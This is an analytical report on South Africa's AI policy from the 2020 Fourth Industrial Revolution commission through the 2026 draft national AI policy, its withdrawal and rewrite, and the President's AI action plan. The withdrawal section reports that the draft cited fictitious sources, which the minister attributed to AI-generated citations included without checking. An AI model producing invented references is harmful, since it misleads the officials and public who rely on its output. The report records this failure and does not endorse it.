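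Mobile operators could not make full use of the television frequencies they bought in 2022 while stations were still broadcasting on them. Those frequencies are above 694 MHz, and in late March 2025 the broadcaster e.tv won a court order suspending the final analogue switch-off. In the 2024/25 annual report, Gungubele, by then deputy minister, gave too generous an account of the government's progress. He wrote that it had switched off all analogue transmitters below 694 MHz in all nine provinces, and that the biggest gain was spectrum for telecoms companies. Elsewhere in the report, officials listed litigation among the year's difficulties.

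Most of the state's money for networks goes to SA Connect, a broadband programme dating from 2013 that serves schools, clinics, public offices and communities. The department set aside R1.7 billion for the programme in 2024/25, but reported spending only 43% of its infrastructure budget. This was partly due to delays, but the figure also understates the work done, because new accounting rules stopped the department from counting advances to state companies as spending.

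The commissioners also wanted the country to own some of its fibre and undersea cables, which it already did. Broadband Infraco, a state company created under a 2007 act, is a shareholder in the cable that runs up the west coast of Africa to Portugal and London. The department is now working on a plan to "rationalise" Broadband Infraco and the signal company Sentech. Malatsi said in *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27* that the department's main focus was faster, cheaper and more reliable connections, especially for poor people in rural areas. Governments had been promising this since well before 2019, so the commission can take little credit for it.

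### The coordination council and the implementation plan

There is no record that the government ever appointed the coordination council. The communications department did keep a budget line called "Presidential Commission on 4IR", whose purpose was to coordinate, monitor and evaluate work across sectors. That is close to the job the commissioners had in mind for the council, though without its members from business, labour and universities. The amounts were small, and the department did not spend most of them:

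| Year | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | R4.5 million | R1.4 million |
| 2024/25 | R3.2 million | R1.4 million |

In 2024/25 the department paid about eighteen times as much, R26 million, in membership fees to the International Telecommunication Union.

The implementation plan that Ndabeni-Abrahams promised in 2020 exists as the PC4IR Strategic Implementation Plan. The department missed its target for coordinating the plan in both 2023/24 and 2024/25. Officials said that in 2024/25 they had coordinated only some projects and did not have enough evidence to show that they had met the target. They proposed quarterly reports and said they would consider formal agreements with the other bodies involved.

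The department's priorities for 2025/26 to 2027/28 no longer included the plan. They still included the Digital Economy Masterplan, which officials had also failed to monitor, for much the same reasons. The department reported no discontinued activities in its annual report. The plan may still be in use somewhere, but nobody seems to have announced that it was continuing or had ended.

The department was poorly placed to coordinate others. From its creation in 2019 until March 2025, it worked under a "start-up" staff structure that was meant to last no more than twelve months. Posts stayed empty, and employees took turns in acting roles. A council with its own staff and the President's backing might have avoided some of these problems.

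Other bodies do parts of the council's work. Chiwewe and Marivate list a presidential meeting on science and innovation, held every two years, and a committee of ministers on the same subject. The science department's advisory council has written its own AI framework for the research system. In Parliament of South Africa's *Vote No 35* (2025), the science minister called the communications department the "lead department" on AI and said the framework was meant to support that department's work. This division of labour is sensible if the two departments keep to it, but neither can overrule the other.

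Gungubele later launched a National AI Stakeholder Forum for researchers, companies and officials. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum* presents it as a way to create a shared vision. The forum brings together many of the groups that the commissioners wanted on the council, but it is consultative and has no power over programmes or budgets.

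The closest thing to a substitute office is the Digital Service Unit in the Presidency, which coordinates the 2025 Digital Transformation Roadmap. The roadmap concerns online public services. The communications department plans to monitor the move of twenty of these services to a single government website in 2027/28, a much narrower task than overseeing the commission's programme.

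## From the report to a national AI policy

The 2020 report contained proposals about AI but was not an AI policy, and the communications department did not begin serious work on one until 2024. That April it circulated a planning discussion document and held an AI Government Summit. Ngcobo noted that AI had not looked like a government priority until then. At the summit, the department promised an expert advisory council. Polity (2024) described the council as yet to be appointed, but Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework that will shape South Africa's AI* (2024) reported later that year that the department had set it up in April.

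### The 2024 framework

The first substantive text was the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (August 2024), a non-binding, thirteen-page document. Officials hoped to finish consulting on it by the end of September, TechCentral reported, but the deadline for comments became 29 November. Officials called the framework a first step towards a policy, which would then be the basis for regulations and "potentially an AI Act".

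About a third of the framework is a "futures triangle" analysis, which sorts the pressures on a country into the push of the present, the pull of the future and the weight of the past. This helps to explain why South Africa might want an AI policy but doesn't help in choosing one. The proposals are grouped into pillars, nine according to the contents page and twelve in the body. Most pillars consist of an aim and two or three bullet points. Under safety and security, for example, officials proposed cybersecurity protocols and a way to identify and reduce risks.

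The framework would not create a regulator. Officials proposed "dedicated AI research centres" but did not mention the AI institute that their own department had launched less than two years before. They gave no budget, timetable or division of responsibilities. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), of the think tank Research ICT Africa, made the fair criticism that the framework needed clearer plans for how it would be implemented and fit with other policies.

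Meanwhile, the science department's advisory council was preparing recommendations for a national AI strategy, in work led by the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. The International Science Council (2025) called the lack of such a strategy an "overriding challenge". The advisory council finished its recommendations in 2025, and the communications department listed them among the sources for its own draft.

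### The draft AI policy

Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in late March 2026. Malatsi gazetted it on 10 April, giving the public until 10 June to comment. The 86-page draft builds on the framework and 32 submissions about it. The pillars changed again, from the five that Baker McKenzie (2026) counted at a parliamentary briefing early in the year to six in the gazetted draft. The draft names education, healthcare and agriculture as critical sectors, and public administration as a "key lever".

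The largest change from the framework was in institutions. The department now proposed to establish:

- a National AI Commission, or Office, to coordinate policy and monitor progress
- an AI Ethics Board to enforce ethical governance
- an AI Regulatory Authority to audit systems and issue certificates
- an AI Ombudsperson, to whom people could take complaints about AI-driven decisions
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear
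- a National AI Safety Institute to develop guidelines with similar bodies abroad
- an AI-powered centre to monitor public services

Existing regulators would keep their own fields, such as privacy and competition, and meet in a new forum that the department would coordinate.

Much of this was at an early stage of design. The Regulatory Authority is called a "Regulatory Council" further down the same page of the draft. The Ethics Board was meant to enforce rules, but officials thought it could be a non-profit company. They modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which pays crash victims out of a levy on fuel, but did not suggest who would pay the equivalent levy on AI. The draft gives no cost for any of the seven bodies.

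Officials described four ways to regulate AI: putting ethics first, regulating flexibly, concentrating on economic growth and following global standards. They listed the drawbacks of each and recommended combining all four. They said in an explanatory note that they had deliberately left the wording open so that experts and industry could help settle the definitions. That is a reasonable way to start a consultation, but a bank or hospital could not have learned from the draft what it would have to do.

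Some duties were clearer. Organisations would have to tell people in plain language when an automated decision affected them, and name an official or body accountable for each system. Developers would have to test high-stakes systems for bias. As in the European Union's AI Act, the rules would be strictest where the risk of harm was greatest. But a licence for high-risk systems was listed only as an "option".

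Officials had planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, but that year ended on 31 March, ten days before the draft appeared in the gazette. The law firm Fasken (2026) told clients to expect the final policy by the end of 2026/27, with sector strategies and regulations starting the year after.

### What came from the commission

The department gave the commission little credit. In the framework, the diagnostic report appears only in the list of references. In the draft, officials named the 2020 report twice in the introduction, once as a national initiative that the policy would help to realise and once as a source of "insights". They did not say what the insights were, and no footnote cites the report.

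The table compares the proposals themselves.

| Subject | 2020 report | Draft AI policy | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Short, combinable courses; training paid for by the employer levy | AI at every level of education; small credentials; reskilling | Resemblance |
| AI institute | New institute inside the state | Review and fund the existing institute | Direct, with shared wording |
| Public data | Secure citizen data; open anonymised datasets | Open data as a public good; trusted repositories | Resemblance |
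| Infrastructure | National data centre; some state ownership of networks | National data centres; foreign cloud services; regional "AI factories" | Resemblance |
| Coordination | Council of government, business, labour, universities and small firms | National AI Commission; forum of regulators | Resemblance |
| Regulation | Adaptive rules; review of existing laws | Risk levels, audits, a regulator and an ombudsperson | Mostly new |
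| Ethics | A principle taken from abroad | An enforcement board and compulsory impact assessments | Mostly new |
| Fairness between generations | Not among the recommendations | A "central pillar" | New |

The best evidence of direct influence is a sentence about the AI institute, in which the department proposed to build capacity in "creative AI, big data analytics, blockchain, and cybersecurity". In Chapter Nine of the diagnostic report, the commissioners had recommended a "creative" institute for the same four things. "Creative" is such an odd word here that coincidence is unlikely. The department probably took the wording from the 2020 report, or from another document that had copied from it.

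In the same passage, officials also said they wanted to review the institute's mandate and make sure it had enough money and staff, which suggests they doubted it had either. They got its name wrong, calling it the "Artificial Institute of South Africa".

The other resemblances are weaker evidence of the report's influence, since most governments writing about AI recommend training, faster networks and experiments supervised by a regulator. The match on procurement is closer than most of these. The commission wanted government orders to give new firms their first market, and the draft policy includes legal exemptions so that the state could buy directly from start-ups and small businesses. On skills, however, the draft leaves out the sector training authorities, which the commission had wanted to use to fund training.

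The department adopted the commission's infrastructure proposal and, like the commission, did not settle who should own the infrastructure. Officials recommended national data centres and partnerships with international cloud companies, but also recorded "a contrary view" that foreign infrastructure would put sensitive South African data at risk.

The draft's approach to public data is more worrying than the 2020 report's. The commission wanted datasets anonymised before release. Officials first limited the "public good" to data that was neither private nor regulated, but in the next sentence they extended it to "local personal data" because of its value as market intelligence. Elsewhere they promised to enforce the privacy act strictly. A company could have cited the passage on personal data to request records that the act protects.

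The proposed National AI Commission is the closest equivalent to the coordination council that the government never appointed. It would have been a standalone office dealing only with AI, with input from government, industry and civil society. The groups named did not include organised labour, which the commissioners had wanted on the council.

The commissioners wanted people to make the final decisions that affect workers. Officials improved on this in the draft policy by extending human oversight to all critical decisions, but they counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of that oversight. In this training method, people rate a model's answers so that it learns to give better ones. It may improve a system that screens benefit claims, but it does not put an official in charge of any particular claim.

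The new material includes protection for children from manipulative systems, support for African languages, and rules on the use of copyrighted work in training. Officials also used ubuntu, a philosophy of interdependence and shared responsibility, to guide the whole policy. The most prominent addition is fairness between generations, or "intergenerational equity". The acting head of the department included it in the foreword, and the section on objectives describes it as a central pillar. But it is not one of the six pillars, and none of the detailed interventions mentions it. Officials would have needed to decide what it required, such as limits on the water and power that data centres use.

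### The withdrawal

The draft lasted sixteen days before Malatsi announced its withdrawal on Sunday 26 April. After reports that some of its sources did not exist, the department had confirmed through internal enquiries that they were fictitious. DLA Piper (2026) put the share of fictitious academic references at no less than 10%. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He said the failure had damaged the credibility of the whole draft, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control.

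The reference list has 67 entries, 28 of which are submissions on the framework. Another seven are journal articles about AI law and ethics in Africa with no links, and no footnote cites them. This does not prove that any of the seven is fake. A bigger weakness is that officials cited no evidence for the superfund, the ombudsperson or any of the other new institutions. The last of the 24 footnotes is on page 21, before the discussion of these bodies, so correcting the reference list would not have strengthened the case for them.

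Cabinet took longer to act. On 5 June Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announced that it had approved the draft policy's withdrawal. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she said a rework would ensure that the policy achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. The notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), took effect when it appeared in the gazette on 12 June. The deadline for comments had passed two days earlier, so the public had formally been free to comment on the discredited draft for the full sixty days.

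Malatsi gave a fuller account in September. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quoted him telling the GovTech conference that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft onwards. He conceded that they had not scrutinised the references in this way, and Whitehead (2026) used his words as the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. This is believable, since ministers do not usually check footnotes. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole review, which also missed an expired timetable and a wrong name for the department's own institute.

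### The rewrite

By late July the government had changed its approach. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, reported that it would issue national guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The change may be less radical than the headline suggests, because officials had already written in the withdrawn draft that a national policy should set core principles to guide sectors, and had planned strategies for each sector. Whether the seven new bodies survive matters more. If they do not, each sector's existing regulator will have to enforce the guidelines, and the department warned in the draft that flexible regulation could produce inconsistent standards.

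Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the expert panel advising on the policy. According to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026), the team set itself a working deadline of 30 November and is due to submit the new draft to Cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the public will not see the draft until Cabinet has approved it for comment. A final policy is therefore unlikely before the middle of 2027.

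Members of parliament have not seen it either. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported on 24 November that officials working on the rewrite had told a committee they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was then considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act, without knowing what was in the policy that was supposed to come first. In August, Malisa-van der Walt had argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* (2026) that the new draft must win back public trust. Keeping the draft secret until Cabinet has approved it will make that harder, because outsiders found the last set of errors only after publication.

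### The President's action plan

Ramaphosa did not wait for the policy. On 20 November, at the end of a five-day visit to Silicon Valley, he gave the government 90 days to write a national AI action plan. SAnews' *President gives government 90 days to develop national AI action plan* (2026) lists its four priorities:

1. Use AI to improve public services, starting with practical applications in areas such as education, healthcare and farming.
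2. Attract investment in data centres and AI computing, so that South Africa can export computing services.
3. Build local ability by giving universities, researchers and start-ups access to advanced models, computing power and data.
4. Prepare for the risks, through cybersecurity, regulation, retraining and measures to stop AI from deepening inequality.

The first and third priorities are close to what the commission recommended. The second goes further. The commissioners had hoped to attract large data centres, but none of their eight recommendations was to export computing power. The plan will also draw on ten points presented by Andile Ngcaba, who chaired the commission's workstream on infrastructure.

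Ramaphosa said that a small team led by the Presidency would run the process and that it must not become a structure that "produces reports without results". He did not mention his own commission, but the description fits it uncomfortably well. The new arrangements differ from those of 2019 in several ways:

| | 2019 commission | AI policy panel | Action plan team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | The President, who delegated the role to the communications minister | Benjamin Rosman, an academic | The Presidency |
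| Task | Advise on the whole 4IR | Advise on one policy | Produce and deliver an AI plan |
| Authority | Advice only | Advice only | To coordinate action across government |
| Deadline | March 2020, missed by five months | 30 November 2026 for the working draft; Cabinet by March 2027 | Mid-February 2027 |

The panel's job is much narrower than that of the commission, whose thirty original members had to cover everything from farming to finance. Its academic chair also makes it more independent than a commission led by a minister. But it can only advise. The action plan team, by contrast, would have the authority the commission lacked if Ramaphosa gave it the power over departments that he described.

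The deadlines fall in an awkward order. The President intends to announce the main parts of the plan in his State of the Nation Address in February, a month before Cabinet is due to receive the policy and before the public can comment on it. Ministers could promise AI in clinics and schools before they have agreed on the safeguards. The fourth priority covers regulation, so the two teams will also have to avoid writing rival sets of rules.

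### Did the delay matter?

In SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026), Rosman said South Africa did not have the luxury of "another five years just discussing" and should have started building "yesterday". He expects the next two to five years to be among the most consequential in the history of technology, as AI moves from answering questions to doing substantial work by itself. DLA Piper named Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as African countries that already had national AI policies, which supports his case for moving faster.

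The opposing view is that waiting has spared the country from premature rules. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, comes closest to this view, treating the withdrawal as an opportunity to build rules in from the start instead of adding them later. Ntshavheni similarly said that the rework would help the policy achieve its goals. This view has some merit. A policy written straight after the 2020 report would have come before ChatGPT and would have needed rewriting within two or three years. The seven new bodies would also have been expensive to set up and then abolish.

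Waiting helps a government only if it learns from the delay, and the draft shows little sign of that. Officials copied most of the futures triangle from the framework, nearly word for word. Their explanation of deep learning lists several kinds of neural network but omits the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. After two years of work, the department again postponed rules for the most capable models, leaving them to "further policy development", although in 2026 those were the systems that most needed attention.
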